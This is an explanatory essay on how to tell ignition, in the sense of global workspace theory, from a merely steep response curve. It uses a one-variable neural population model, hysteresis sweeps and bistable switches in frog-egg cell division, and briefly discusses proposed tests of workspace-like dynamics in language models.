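# Telling ignition from a steep response curve in brains and artificial networks

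## What ignition is and why steepness alone does not establish it

In the 1980s, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory to explain how some of the information in a brain becomes conscious. According to the theory, a brain contains many specialised processors, for recognising faces or parsing sentences, for example, which work in parallel and without awareness. They share a single workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts whatever enters it to all of them at once. A person can then talk about the content, keep it in mind and reason with it. On this theory, being conscious of something consists in that general availability.

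In the neuronal version of global workspace theory, which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache developed, ignition is the proposed mechanism by which a content enters the workspace. In ignition, a network passes abruptly from weak local activity to strong, widespread activity that sustains itself. Experimenters often look for it by strengthening a stimulus step by step and plotting the response. A sudden rise in the plot does not establish ignition, because a system can respond very sharply to a small change in input without any self-sustaining activity. The same question arises for artificial networks. After the company Anthropic reported a workspace-like structure in its language model Claude, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that ignition there "remains to be fully demonstrated".

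### The workspace as a network of neurons

*The Global Neuronal Workspace Model of Conscious Access* (Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache, 2011) places the workspace in neurons whose long axons link distant cortical areas. These neurons are especially common in prefrontal, parietotemporal and cingulate cortex, but no single centre gathers the information. Conscious access has two phases. In the first, between roughly 100 and 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, activity spreads from sensory areas to higher ones without awareness. In the second, if the stimulus fits the person's current goals and attention, the higher areas send signals back down that amplify it, and a fraction of the workspace neurons keep firing while inhibition silences the rest.

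A simulation shows how the amplification works. In a 2003 paper, reprinted in Sergent's doctoral thesis *Dynamique de l'accès à la conscience* (2005), Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux modelled four areas in a hierarchy. Fast synapses carry signals up the hierarchy, and slower NMDA synapses carry signals down. An NMDA synapse has more effect on a neuron that is already partly excited, so a signal from above has the most effect where a signal from below has just arrived. When the modellers stimulated the lowest level for 40 milliseconds, a short burst of firing travelled up. The highest areas sent signals back down, which set off sustained firing about 80 milliseconds later.

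This result depends on the long-distance connections. In a later version of the model, Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, first stimulated a single column of cortex with its local loops intact, and its firing died away almost as soon as the stimulus stopped. When they joined several columns by long-distance connections and repeated the stimulation, very brief stimuli still produced only a brief pulse, but beyond a critical duration the activity reverberated for 200 to 300 milliseconds. An identical stimulus could also succeed on one trial and fail on another, depending on the spontaneous activity at the time. Dehaene (2026), in *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, a lecture at the Collège de France, uses the term "failed ignition" for a short burst in the workspace neurons that is not sustained, so activity in these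 neurons is not enough for ignition.

### What the definition contains

The 2003 paper describes conscious access as a "sudden self-amplifying bifurcation leading to a global brain-scale pattern of activity". Dehaene and Naccache describe it in nearly the same words in 2026, as a "sudden, nonlinear, self-amplifying bifurcation into a sustained, broadly distributed neural state". A bifurcation is a change in the number or kind of states a system can settle into, which happens when some quantity, such as stimulus strength, passes a critical value. The other words in the description differ greatly in how strong a claim they make.

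"Sudden" can mean that activity changes quickly in time. Dehaene (2026) reports in *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience* that, in recordings of the brain's magnetic field, trials on which people saw a stimulus diverge sharply after some 200 to 300 milliseconds from trials on which they missed it. A graded system can also change quickly. "Sudden" can also mean that the response changes abruptly between one stimulus strength and the next, and only this kind of suddenness appears on a plot of response against strength. "Nonlinear" is a weaker term still, since it means only that the response is not proportional to the input, which is true of any response that levels off.

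"Self-amplifying" activity requires feedback, meaning that it acts back on its own causes. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing independent of report* (2021), Sergent and colleagues attribute the bifurcation to such feedback, in the form of reciprocal coupling between areas within the global network. Strong enough feedback also makes the activity "sustained", though not permanent. Dehaene requires it to last at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and calls it metastable, meaning that it holds for a while and then gives way. "Broadly distributed" does not mean that every neuron fires, because in the theory the pattern of active and silent neurons fixes the content. A brain in which all neurons fired together would be having an epileptic seizure.

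Some papers mean less than this by "ignition". *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* (2024), a study with electrodes inside the skull, defines it as "nonlinear brain activation to small stimulus changes", which a steep curve satisfies. *Cortical ignition dynamics is tightly linked to the core organisation* (2020), a modelling study, uses the word for a switch from a low firing state to a high one in a system that can have both. Finding ignition in the 2024 sense is not yet evidence of ignition in the 2020 sense. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (2009) lists the two as separate conditions for consciousness. The signal must reach a threshold of duration and intensity, and the resulting activity must then ignite into a self-sustained state.

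### All-or-none entry or degrees of fame

Dehaene's version of the theory depends on the stronger sense of ignition. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) contrasts Dehaene with fellow philosopher Daniel Dennett, who compared consciousness to "fame in the brain". For Dehaene, a content either ignites and reaches every available processor or does not become conscious. For Dennett, a content can be more or less famous, influencing some processes and not others, and there is no single workspace for it to enter. The two largely agreed on the rest. Dennett (2001) accepted that researchers were converging on a version of the global neuronal workspace, and set out to restate it in other terms.

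If entry is all-or-none, there can be a sharp line between what a person is conscious of and what they are not. If fame comes in degrees, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether someone was conscious of a briefly flashed word, and the unity of consciousness is also in some doubt. Schwitzgebel notes that the choice between these views also affects which artificial systems could plausibly be conscious, depending on their design.

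Some visual illusions provide evidence for partial fame. They change what people report about an object's size but not how wide people open their fingers to grasp it, so the correct size seems to be available for grasping but not for speech. Schwitzgebel lists several answers open to a defender of ignition: such cases may be atypical, unconscious processors may exchange some information directly, and people may report their experience badly. These answers are reasonable, but they make the view hard to refute with individual cases, so the dynamics of entry are a better place to look for a difference.

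Dehaene has already conceded part of this point. In an experiment by King, Pescetelli and Dehaene, people judged the orientation of a faint flashed pattern and were right on 58% of the trials on which they reported seeing nothing. A classifier trained on brain signals from one moment kept working for about 447 milliseconds on seen trials and 288 milliseconds on unseen ones. Dehaene concludes that an unseen stimulus can pass through virtually all the same processing steps with less amplitude and for less time, and that the all-or-none separation is "true only in first approximation". These results are compatible with ignition, since the low state of a two-state system need not be silent. But they mean that activity in a late stage, even a good deal of it, is weak evidence for or against ignition.

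### A dimmer and a latching switch

Much of the evidence for ignition starts from a response curve. In a 2007 experiment that Dehaene describes, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds and followed it, after a delay of 16 to 100 milliseconds, with letters that masked it. Longer delays made the digit easier to see. Early brain responses grew roughly in step with the delay. A late wave, about 370 milliseconds after the digit, stayed small at short delays and then rose steeply. The fraction of digits that people reported seeing followed a similar curve.

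Two lamps with different mechanisms can produce the same steep curve. Each has a knob that runs from 0 to 10. The first lamp has a very sensitive dimmer: it gives 10% of its light at 4.4, half at 4.5 and 90% at 4.6. The second has a latching switch. Its knob sends current through a magnet, and when the current reaches 4.5 units, the magnet closes a contact and the lamp comes on. Once lit, the lamp adds 2 units to that current. Someone who turns both knobs up from 0 and notes the brightness at each whole number will find both lamps dark at 4 and bright at 5, and will draw the same curve for both.

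Turning the knobs back down reveals a difference between the lamps. The dimmed lamp is dark again at 4. The latched lamp is still on at 4 and at 3, because its own 2 units keep the total above 4.5, and it goes out only below 2.5. Finer readings on the way up might have caught the dimmed lamp at half brightness, but they would not have been a sure way to tell the lamps apart, because a dimmer with a narrow enough transition would fit the readings however close together they were.

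The lamps illustrate the usual terms for such systems. The knob position is the input. The state is everything one needs to know about the system, besides the input, to predict what it will do next. For the second lamp, this includes whether the contact is open or closed. The response curve plots the settled or final response against the strength of the input. Its steepness, or gain, is how much the response changes for a small change in input. Its transition width is the change in input that takes the response from 10% to 90% of its range, which is 0.2 for the dimmer. The current that the lit lamp sends through its own magnet is feedback.

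A fixed point is a state that the system's own dynamics leave unchanged while the input is constant. A ball at the bottom of a valley and a ball balanced on a ridge are both at fixed points, but only the ball in the valley is in a stable state, meaning that it returns there after a small push. With the knob at 4, the dimmed lamp has one stable state and the latched lamp has two, on and off. Sergent and Dehaene, in a 2004 paper that the thesis also reprints, likewise drew the curve of conscious access with a range of inputs in which a high and a low state of activity coexist. Above the jump, their curve keeps rising gently, so entry into consciousness can be all-or-none even if the contents then vary in intensity.

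Four marks could show that a network behaves like the latching switch. It may have two stable states under the same input. It may show hysteresis, which means that its response to an input depends on whether the input rose or fell to its present value. Its activity may outlast its input, just as the second lamp would stay lit with the knob at 0 if its own current added 5 units instead of 2. And repeated trials with the same stimulus near the threshold may give responses that cluster into strong and weak, with few in between. A single neuron could show all four marks without any ignition of a workspace, so recordings from several areas are also needed to show that the activity is widespread.

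Averaging over trials can make ignition look gradual. If a latched lamp comes on in half of all trials, its mean brightness is one half, the same as a dimmed lamp at 4.5. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux warned in 2003 that an apparently gradual change in what people can report might come from averaging trials with full awareness and trials with none. Dehaene also calls mean activity a poor signature of a bifurcation, because it could be nonlinear and yet continuous. The steepness of an average curve is therefore not enough to establish ignition or rule it out.

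### Steepness in artificial networks

An artificial neural network is made of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it, and the result is the unit's activation. Units that operate in parallel form a layer. In a feedforward pass, the network runs once from input to output, and no layer's output returns to an earlier layer. A looped network applies the same computation repeatedly to its own state, so it has feedback and can settle into a stable state.

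A single unit without feedback can be as steep as one likes. Suppose that its activation is

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − c))),

where x is the input, c is the input at which the activation reaches one half, and k sets the steepness. The transition width is then 2 ln 9 / k, or about 4.4/k. With k = 1 the activation needs a change of 4.4 in the input to go from 10% to 90%; with k = 100 it needs 0.044, and on most graphs the curve would pass for a step. Yet each value of x still gives exactly one value of y, whatever k is. Depth can have the same effect as a large k. Ten layers that each double a small difference multiply it by 1,024 in one feedforward pass.

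Dehaene and Naccache propose testing Claude with stimuli of graded strength, such as an image at rising contrast, to see whether the workspace-like representations switch on at a threshold while earlier layers respond more smoothly. A steep feedforward response would also pass this test. They prefer presenting stimuli exactly at the threshold over many runs and looking for two clusters of responses. This test is stricter, but random variation in the input can still produce two clusters from a steep, single-state response by pushing it to one end of its range or the other.

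## A one-variable model that passes from steep to bistable

The dimmer and the latching switch are different devices, but a single equation can behave like either one, depending on how strongly a system's activity feeds back on itself. The equation describes the average activity x of a group of neurons that excite one another:

τ dx/dt = −x + 1 / (1 + exp(−k(wx + I − θ))).

The activity x runs from 0, when the neurons are silent, to 1, when they fire as fast as they can. The group receives an outside input I and also excites itself by an amount wx, where w is the feedback strength. The fraction on the right has the same S-shape as the response of the single artificial unit described earlier. It reaches one half when the total excitation wx + I equals the threshold θ, and k sets how steeply it rises there. The activity moves towards the value of this fraction, and the time constant τ sets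 how quickly.

Uribarri and Mindlin (2019), in *Resonant features in a forced population of excitatory neurons*, identify this equation as a one-population version of the Wilson-Cowan model, a standard description of average activity in neural tissue. They compared it with a model they derived from individual neurons, each of which excited all the others. Both models had a range of conditions with one low and one high stable state, but the detailed model had only one stable state when the neurons differed too much in excitability. The detailed model could also oscillate briefly before settling, which a model with a single variable cannot do. The equation therefore predicts fairly well how many stable states such a group can have, but less well how the group moves between them.

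### Finding the steady states

At a fixed point, which modellers also call a steady state, x no longer changes. Setting dx/dt to zero gives

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(wx + I − θ))).

Because x is on both sides, there is no simple formula for the activity that a given input produces. The reverse question is easy. The equation is equivalent to x/(1 − x) = exp(k(wx + I − θ)), and taking logarithms and rearranging gives

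I = θ − wx + (1/k) ln(x/(1 − x)).

For any activity between 0 and 1, this is the one input that can hold it steady. Two different activities can share an input only if I does not rise all the way as x goes from 0 to 1. Its slope is

dI/dx = 1/(k x(1 − x)) − w.

The product x(1 − x) is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so the slope is smallest there, at 4/k − w. If kw is below 4, the slope is positive everywhere and each input has one steady state. If kw is above 4, the slope is negative over a middle range of x, so I rises, falls and rises again as x increases. Some inputs then have three steady states, of which only the outer two are stable.

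To see where the number 4 comes from, suppose that the activity rises slightly. This strengthens the feedback, which raises the level towards which the activity moves. The activity sinks back if that level rises by less than the activity did, and keeps climbing if it rises by more. The ratio of the two rises is kw·x(1 − x), which is at most kw/4. Two stable states require this ratio to exceed 1 somewhere between silence and full activity, so kw must exceed 4.

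Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, finds the same boundary for a single model neuron that excites itself, with k absorbed into the feedback strength. A similar rule holds for networks with both excitation and inhibition. According to *Transitions between asynchronous and synchronous states*, such a network can jump between a low and a high state only if the excitatory neurons' effect on one another, multiplied by the steepest slope of their response, exceeds a fixed value, though exceeding it may not be enough.

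### Four strengths of feedback

With k = 4 and θ = 1, the model can have two stable states only if w exceeds 1. Without feedback (w = 0), the activity reaches 10% at an input of 0.45 and 90% at 1.55, a transition width of 1.10. At the steepest point the gain is 1, so a small rise in input raises the activity by the same amount.

At w = 0.9, the transition width is only 0.38 and the peak gain is 10. These values follow from the formula for I, which gives a width of (ln 81)/k − 0.8w and a peak gain of 1/(4/k − w) as long as kw is below 4. Feedback has made the response ten times as steep when measured by peak gain, and about three times as steep when measured by width. Although the system amplifies its own activity, each input still has only one steady state, so the response remains graded. If a disturbance pushes the activity up or down while the input stays the same, the activity returns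 to where it was.

At w = 1 the curve becomes vertical at a single point, where I = 0.5 and x = 0.5. The gain there is infinite, but no input has more than one steady state, so even an infinitely steep point on a response curve does not prove that a system has two states. Mathematicians call this boundary case a cusp. *Impact of heavy-tailed synaptic strength distributions on self-sustained activity* (2026) describes the same kind of boundary in a more realistic network of spiking neurons, where the low and high states join continuously at the cusp, with a slope that grows without limit.

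At w = 1.5 the system is bistable for inputs between I = 0.146 and I = 0.354. At I = 0.25, for example, its two stable states are 0.07 and 0.93. As the input rises from 0, the activity increases gradually from 0.02 to 0.21, then jumps to 0.96 at I = 0.354. If the input then falls, the activity stays high until I = 0.146, where it drops from 0.79 to 0.04. At zero input the only steady state is 0.02, so a system with this much feedback falls back once its input ends, even if the input had switched it fully on.

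At w = 2 the switching points are +0.266 and −0.266, so the range with two stable states now includes zero input, where the activity can settle at 0.02 or 0.98. A brief pulse of input can switch the system on, and it then stays on until a negative input, such as inhibition from other neurons, switches it off. Activity persists without input only when the feedback strength w is above about 1.68. Between 1 and 1.68 the system is still bistable for some inputs, but its activity falls back once the input is removed. Activity that dies away after the input ends therefore does not rule out bistability.

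When Dehaene and Changeux weakened the connections from higher areas to lower ones in their simulation, a stimulus had to last longer to cause ignition. Once the connections were weak enough, no stimulus could cause it, however strong. The one-variable model behaves similarly. As w falls from 2 to 1.5, the input needed to switch the system on rises from 0.266 to 0.354, and at w = 1 the jump disappears.

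Modellers can also hold the input constant and vary the feedback, w. With I = 0, the equation has two stable states when w is between about 1.68 and about 5.28. Below this range only the low state exists, and above it only the high one. The whole-brain model in *Cortical ignition dynamics is tightly linked to the core organisation* has a similar range for the strength of its long-distance connections, from 0.945, the "ignition point", to 2.545, the "flaring point". Each simulated area had only one state when the modellers isolated it with the same settings, so the two states came from the connections between areas. Because the equation has a single variable, it can show how feedback produces two states but not how connections between areas produce them or how activity spreads.

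### How a stable state disappears

At each switching point, a stable state and an unstable one meet and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. At w = 1.5 and I = 0.25, the low stable state is at 0.07 and the unstable state is at 0.50. At I = 0.35 they have moved to 0.18 and 0.25. At I = 0.354 they merge at 0.21. For any higher input neither exists, so the activity settles in the high state. When the input falls, the high state and the unstable state also approach each other, and they merge at 0.79.

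The unstable state determines how large a disturbance must be to switch the system. With the input at 0.25, a disturbance has to raise the activity from 0.07 to above 0.50, after which the feedback carries it the rest of the way. With the input at 0.35, a rise from 0.18 to just above 0.25 is enough. A small random disturbance can therefore switch a system early when it is close to its switching point, so the input at which it jumps will vary between attempts.

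The states merge where dI/dx = 0, which gives x(1 − x) = 1/(kw). At w = 1.5 the right-hand side is 1/6, so x is 0.21 or 0.79. The formula for I then gives input values of 0.354 and 0.146, respectively. Beer's general formula gives the same two input values.

Variables other than a stimulus can also cause a saddle-node bifurcation. Some neuroscientists have proposed that activity across the whole cortex passes through one at the point where an anaesthetic causes loss of consciousness. The drug could do this by changing I, w or k in the equation.

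### Steepness without feedback

With w = 0, the steady state follows the same formula as the single artificial unit, whose response can be arbitrarily steep. At k = 100, for example, the peak gain is 25. The table compares this fifth case with the other four. For the two bistable cases, it gives the transition width that an experimenter would find by slowly raising the input from a low value.

| k | w | kw | Transition width as the input rises | Inputs with two stable states | Activity at zero input |
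|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | none | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.38 | none | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.053 | 0.146 to 0.354 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.016 | −0.266 to 0.266 | 0.02 or 0.98 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.044 | none | almost 0 |

The system without feedback in the last row has a narrower transition than the bistable system with w = 1.5, because the bistable one begins to rise noticeably before it jumps. The system without feedback has a wider transition than the bistable system with w = 2, so no cut-off in steepness could separate the two bistable systems from the other three.

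### Ultrasensitivity and bistability in cell biology

Cell biologists face the same problem. Many cell decisions, such as when to divide, are all-or-none, although the chemical signals that trigger them vary continuously. Jeynes-Smith and Araujo (2021), in *Ultrasensitivity and bistability in covalent-modification cycles with positive autoregulation*, distinguish two types of switch. An ultrasensitive system, like the dimmer, has a steep, S-shaped response with one stable state for each level of the stimulus. A bistable system is like the latching switch. Ferrell and Ha (2014), in *Ultrasensitivity part III*, compare the first to a doorbell, which sounds only while someone presses it, and the second to a light switch, which stays where someone puts it.

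Biologists usually describe the steepness of a response with the Hill function,

Y = Y_max · Xⁿ / (Kⁿ + Xⁿ),

where X is the amount of the signal, Y is the response, Y_max is the largest response and K is the amount of signal that produces half of it. The exponent n is the Hill coefficient. To estimate it from data, researchers find the signals that give 10% and 90% of the largest response and calculate

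n = ln 81 / ln(X₉₀/X₁₀).

To take the response from 10% to 90%, the signal must grow 81-fold if n = 1, ninefold if n = 2, and threefold if n = 4. Written in terms of ln X, the Hill function is exactly the S-shaped curve of the equation without feedback, with n in place of k. The Hill coefficient therefore measures a response's steepness over its whole range, and it has the same limitation as the transition width. As *Ultrasensitive response motifs* points out, it also differs from the local steepness at any one signal level, which is why the peak gain and the transition width could give different results for the effect of feedback.

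Cells have several ways to produce high Hill coefficients without feedback. In 1981, Albert Goldbeter and Daniel Koshland analysed a protein that one enzyme switches on and another switches off. When there is enough protein to keep both enzymes working at full capacity, a slight advantage for one enzyme shifts nearly all of the protein to the form it produces. Jeynes-Smith and Araujo describe this as the first known example of unlimited ultrasensitivity, meaning that the response can become as steep as one likes. In the one-variable model, this corresponds to raising k with w at 0.

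A chain of reactions can also sharpen a response. In an example by Ferrell and Ha, each of three proteins activates the next, and each step has a Hill coefficient of 4. A 1.7-fold change in the input produces a threefold change in the first protein, a ninefold change in the second and an 81-fold change in the third. *Ultrasensitivity in signaling cascades revisited* gives the general rule that the local sensitivities of the steps multiply. Successive layers in a feedforward pass have the same effect.

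Conversely, feedback alone does not make a cell's switch bistable. Ferrell and Ha consider a protein that promotes its own activation at a rate proportional to the amount already active, while a second reaction inactivates it, also in proportion to that amount. Whatever the rates, this system never has more than one stable state for a given input. When they make the feedback ultrasensitive, with a Hill coefficient of 5, two stable states appear. The system can also be bistable if the inactivating enzyme saturates, but steep feedback makes bistability much easier to obtain. In the one-variable model, bistability depends on the product of k and w.

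Real cells combine the two. The switch that starts cell division in frog eggs is bistable, and experiments have measured the steepness of its parts separately. Cdc25C, a protein in the switch's feedback loop, responds to the loop's central enzyme with a Hill coefficient of about 11, so a 50% increase in the enzyme raises the protein's response from 10% to 90% of its maximum. Another protein in the loop, Wee1A, has a coefficient of about 3.5. The steepness of these responses helps to explain why the switch is bistable, but neither coefficient is enough to show that it is.

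The cases w = 1.5 and w = 2 also have counterparts in cells. Jeynes-Smith and Araujo distinguish toggle switches, which turn off again when the stimulus falls far enough, from one-way switches, which never do. The system with w = 1.5 is a toggle switch, and the system with w = 2 is a one-way switch if its input, like a chemical concentration, cannot be negative.

Bistability is useful when a signal is noisy. If the signal wavers around the threshold of a very steep system with one state, the output flickers on and off, which *The stochastic behavior of a molecular switching circuit with feedback* calls "chatter". A steeper response makes this worse. A bistable system has separate thresholds for switching on and off, so small fluctuations around either one do not keep reversing it, and a wider gap between the thresholds makes it more reliable.

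### Why a fitted slope cannot decide

Researchers often fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to their measurements and report its slope. The fit assumes that each input has one typical response, so it cannot show that an input has two. If every trial starts from the low state, measurements of a bistable system follow only its lower branch up to the jump. The data then omit the upper branch at those inputs, and no fitting method can recover it.

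If an experimenter raises the input from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, the system with k = 4, θ = 1 and w = 1.5 gives readings of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.97 and 0.98. A system without feedback, with k = 60 and a threshold of 0.335, gives 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.11, 0.98 and 1.00. The two sets differ by at most about 0.05, so a modest measurement error would hide the difference. If the experimenter then lowers the input from 0.5 to 0.2, the first system gives 0.90 and the second still gives nearly 0.

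Measuring in finer steps can show that a transition is too wide to be a jump, as in the case w = 0.9, but it cannot show that a transition has no width, as with the two lamps. A statistical comparison between a sigmoid and a perfect step has the same limit, because even if the step fits clearly better, the result could come from either two stable states or a very large k.

Noise can also erase the difference in steepness. If the effective input varies randomly from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging over many trials turns a perfect step into a smooth curve with a transition width of 0.26. The averaged curve for the system with w = 0 and k = 100 has the same width. In both cases, the fitted slope mainly measures the variation in the input.

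*Crosstalk and Signaling Switches in Mitogen-Activated Protein Kinase Cascades* reports that JNK, a stress-responsive protein, switched on fully or not at all in individual mammalian cells. Across populations of cells, the response rose smoothly, with apparent Hill coefficients between 3 and 10, depending on cell type and the kind of stress. The steepness of a population average depends on how much the cells' thresholds differ, so a low coefficient did not show that individual cells responded gradually.

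The shape of the response curve also depends on when activity is measured. At w = 1.5 and an input of 0.36, just beyond the switching point, only the high state exists. But activity rises very slowly past 0.21, where the other two states have just vanished, and takes more than 35τ to go from 0.02 to 0.9. After 10τ it has reached only 0.18. Over any fixed period, a small enough change in input makes only a small change in activity, so a plot of activity at a set time after the stimulus is continuous even for a bistable system. Brain recordings are usually plotted this way, so a curve without a visible jump does not rule out bistability.

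Dehaene and Changeux suggested that the threshold in their simulation may explain the S-shaped curves psychologists obtain when they ask people whether they saw a brief stimulus. That may be right, but a system with only one stable state would also produce such curves, so they are weak evidence for the mechanism. The same ambiguity affects work on language models. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, uses the slope of a sigmoid fitted across a model's layers to measure ignition, but accepts that such a fit can be consistent with either a graded change or a true step.

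The remedy is to measure steepness and bistability separately. *Robust Network Topologies for Generating Switch-Like Cellular Responses* measures steepness with a Hill coefficient calculated from the 10% and 90% levels, and looks for bistability by running the input forwards and then backwards. *Rate and oscillatory switching dynamics of a multilayer visual microcircuit model* applies the same pair of measurements to a simulated circuit of the visual cortex. The two measurements can disagree. In *Basic Properties of the p38 Signaling Pathway in Response to Hyperosmotic Shock*, Ben Messaoud, Katzarova and López (2015) exposed immature frog eggs to a concentrated solution and found that a stress-related protein, p38, responded steeply. Its responses fell into two clusters, one strong and one weak, but showed little hysteresis.

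## Hysteresis as a test for two stable states

To test for hysteresis, an experimenter starts with a weak input, raises it in small steps and notes the input at which the response switches on. The experimenter goes slightly past that point, then lowers the input through the same steps and notes where the response switches off. A system with two stable states should switch off at a lower input than it switched on at, as the latched lamp did. Any system that is slow to respond will do the same, so the experimenter has to repeat the sweep at lower speeds and see whether the gap between the two thresholds closes.

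### Lag and true hysteresis

Suppose a system has one stable state for each input, but its response trails the input by a time d. If the input rises at a rate r, the response at each moment matches the input from a time d earlier, which was lower by rd. The system seems to switch on at an input that is rd too high and, when the input falls at the same rate, to switch off at one that is rd too low. The gap between these two points is 2rd, so halving the sweep rate halves the gap. Lag also widens the gap in a bistable system, but there a slower sweep reduces only the part due to lag, and the distance between the system's two switching points remains.

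The one-variable model behaves this way. The table gives the gap between the input at which activity rises above one half and the input at which it falls back below one half, with k = 4 and θ = 1.

| Time taken to change the input by 1 | Gap at w = 0 | Gap at w = 0.9 | Gap at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100τ | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 1,000τ | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 10,000τ | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.22 |

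As the sweep slows, the gap at w = 1.5 levels off near 0.21, the distance between the switching points, while the other two shrink towards zero. At the fastest speed, though, the gap at w = 0.9 is five times as wide as the gap without feedback, even though both systems have only one stable state for every input. A single fast sweep can therefore make a steep system look bistable. This happens because the feedback that makes the response steep also slows it. Near the middle of its range, the activity almost sustains itself and takes about 10τ to settle.

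A sweep can also be too slow, because random disturbances can switch a bistable system early and a slower sweep gives them more time to do so. With enough noise and a slow enough sweep, the gap between the upward and downward switching points closes even in a system that has two stable states. The sweep has to be slow compared with the time the system needs to settle, but fast compared with the time it usually takes to switch by chance.

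Slow processes cause the opposite error. If some part of a system takes an hour to recover from strong activity, sweeps lasting two minutes and four minutes may show much the same gap, and the experimenter may mistake it for true hysteresis. To avoid this, the experimenter can skip the sweep, set the input between the two thresholds, start the system once from the low state and once from the high state, and wait to see whether the two responses converge.

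*Neuromorphic Implementation of Attractor Dynamics* shows why sweep speed matters. In its simulated circuit, two groups of neurons compete while a picture changes gradually from a man's face into a kneeling girl. The evidence for the two was equal after 10 seconds, but the girl's group overtook the other only at 15.5 seconds. When the modellers weakened the feedback within each group, the delay shrank and then disappeared. Bistability could explain this, but so could lag, because weaker feedback also speeds up a system with one stable state. Sweeps at several speeds would separate the two explanations. The same applies to the image-recognition networks in *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, which switch at different points when one image changes into another and back.

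### The cell-division switch in frog eggs

Cell biologists used the two-start version of the test on the switch that starts cell division in frog eggs. The switch's central enzyme is Cdc2, also called Cdk1, which works only when bound to a protein called cyclin. Biologists can study the switch in a test tube because the contents of crushed eggs continue to pass in and out of mitosis, the stage in which the chromosomes separate. Solomon and colleagues had already shown that Cdc2 switches on abruptly once cyclin exceeds a threshold.

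Two theories could explain that result. In 1993, Béla Novák and John Tyson proposed that feedback makes the switch bistable, so that a cell needs more cyclin to enter mitosis than to stay in it (*The bistable mitotic switch in fission yeast*). In a rival model by Albert Goldbeter, Cdc2 switches on and off at the same cyclin concentration, and the cycle repeats because active Cdc2 causes cyclin to be destroyed after a delay. Solomon's experiment measured only the threshold for switching on, which both theories predict, but a review, *On the assembly of the mitotic spindle, bistability and hysteresis*, credits it with demonstrating bistability.

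Sha, Moore and colleagues (2003) measured both thresholds in *Hysteresis drives cell-cycle transitions in Xenopus laevis egg extracts*. They added a form of cyclin that the extract could not break down and used a drug to stop the extract from making more, which kept the concentration fixed. In one series they stopped production before mitosis and looked for the lowest concentration that would start it. In the other they let the extract enter mitosis first and looked for the lowest concentration that would keep it there. The threshold for starting mitosis was between 32 and 40 nanomolar (nM), and the threshold for staying in it was between 16 and 24 nM. At 24 and 32 nM the extract could be in either state, depending on which one it had started in.

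The experimenters held each extract at a fixed cyclin concentration, although Virginia Tech's *Mathematical Prediction Of 'On-Off' Switches In Cell Division Proven* (2003) describes the experiment as letting cyclin fall to 30 or even 20 units while the switch stayed on. Fixed concentrations are the stronger design because a changing input adds its own lag.

The extracts in the second series had also gone on making proteins for an hour longer, and one of those proteins, Cdc25A, helps to activate Cdc2. Sha and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with protein production stopped at the same time in both series, using ordinary, degradable cyclin to drive the extract into mitosis. The threshold for switching off was still two to three times lower than the threshold for switching on.

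The extracts also responded more slowly near the threshold. At 60 nM or more, mitosis began 30 minutes after the cyclin was added. At 50 nM it took 45 minutes, and at 40 nM, just above the threshold, it took 60. A system near a saddle-node bifurcation should slow down like this, so the delays support the theory. They also make the measured threshold a little less certain. In a related comparison, extracts at 32 nM stayed in whichever state they started in for about 70 minutes, not much longer than the 60 minutes that extracts at 40 nM needed to enter mitosis. Some of those that stayed off might have switched on later, so the true threshold may be slightly lower than the measured one.

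According to Stanford University's *Bistable Switches and Cell Cycle Oscillations*, a second laboratory found the same pattern in 2003. Joseph Pomerening and colleagues found that Cdc2 activity rose sharply above about 70 nM of cyclin and, when they started in mitosis, fell sharply at about 40 nM. These thresholds are higher than those of Sha and colleagues, who found a much lower one when they used a more active batch of cyclin. Comparing an on threshold from one preparation with an off threshold from another would therefore prove nothing. But in both laboratories the on threshold was roughly twice the off threshold, which a model with a single threshold cannot explain.

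A further prediction was that DNA the cell has not finished copying would raise the threshold for switching on, because it works against the feedback that activates Cdc2. The threshold rose from 40 nM to between 80 and 100 nM, much as weakening w raises the switching-on point in the one-variable model.

A system can be bistable in a test tube without relying on bistability in normal life. Stanford University reports that intact frog embryos need the bistable switch in their first cell cycle after fertilisation, but not in the next eleven. The same laboratory measured an even steeper response in the machinery that destroys cyclin, with a Hill coefficient of about 17, but so far only suspects that this machinery is bistable.

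### Cutting the feedback loop

An experimenter can also find two stable states without a sweep. Angeli, Ferrell and Sontag (2004), in *Detection of multistability, bifurcations, and hysteresis*, showed that for many systems, the behavior of the complete system can be inferred from measurements made with its feedback blocked. The experimenter cuts the feedback loop at one point, so that the output y no longer acts on the system, and supplies an artificial signal u in its place. Plotting the settled output for each value of u gives a curve, y = g(u).

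In the intact system, the feedback signal u is the output y, so the steady states are the points where the curve crosses the diagonal y = u. As in the one-variable model, a crossing is stable if the curve's slope there is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. When an S-shaped curve crosses the diagonal three times, only the outer two crossings are stable.

For the one-variable model, cutting the loop means replacing the activity x in the feedback term wx with u, which gives

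g(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(wu + I − θ))).

With k = 4, θ = 1, w = 1.5 and I = 0.25, this curve crosses the diagonal at 0.07, 0.50 and 0.93, the three steady states found earlier. The open-loop curve has one output for each u, so it shows no hysteresis. Its steepness is still informative because the experimenter knows that the output feeds back and how strongly.

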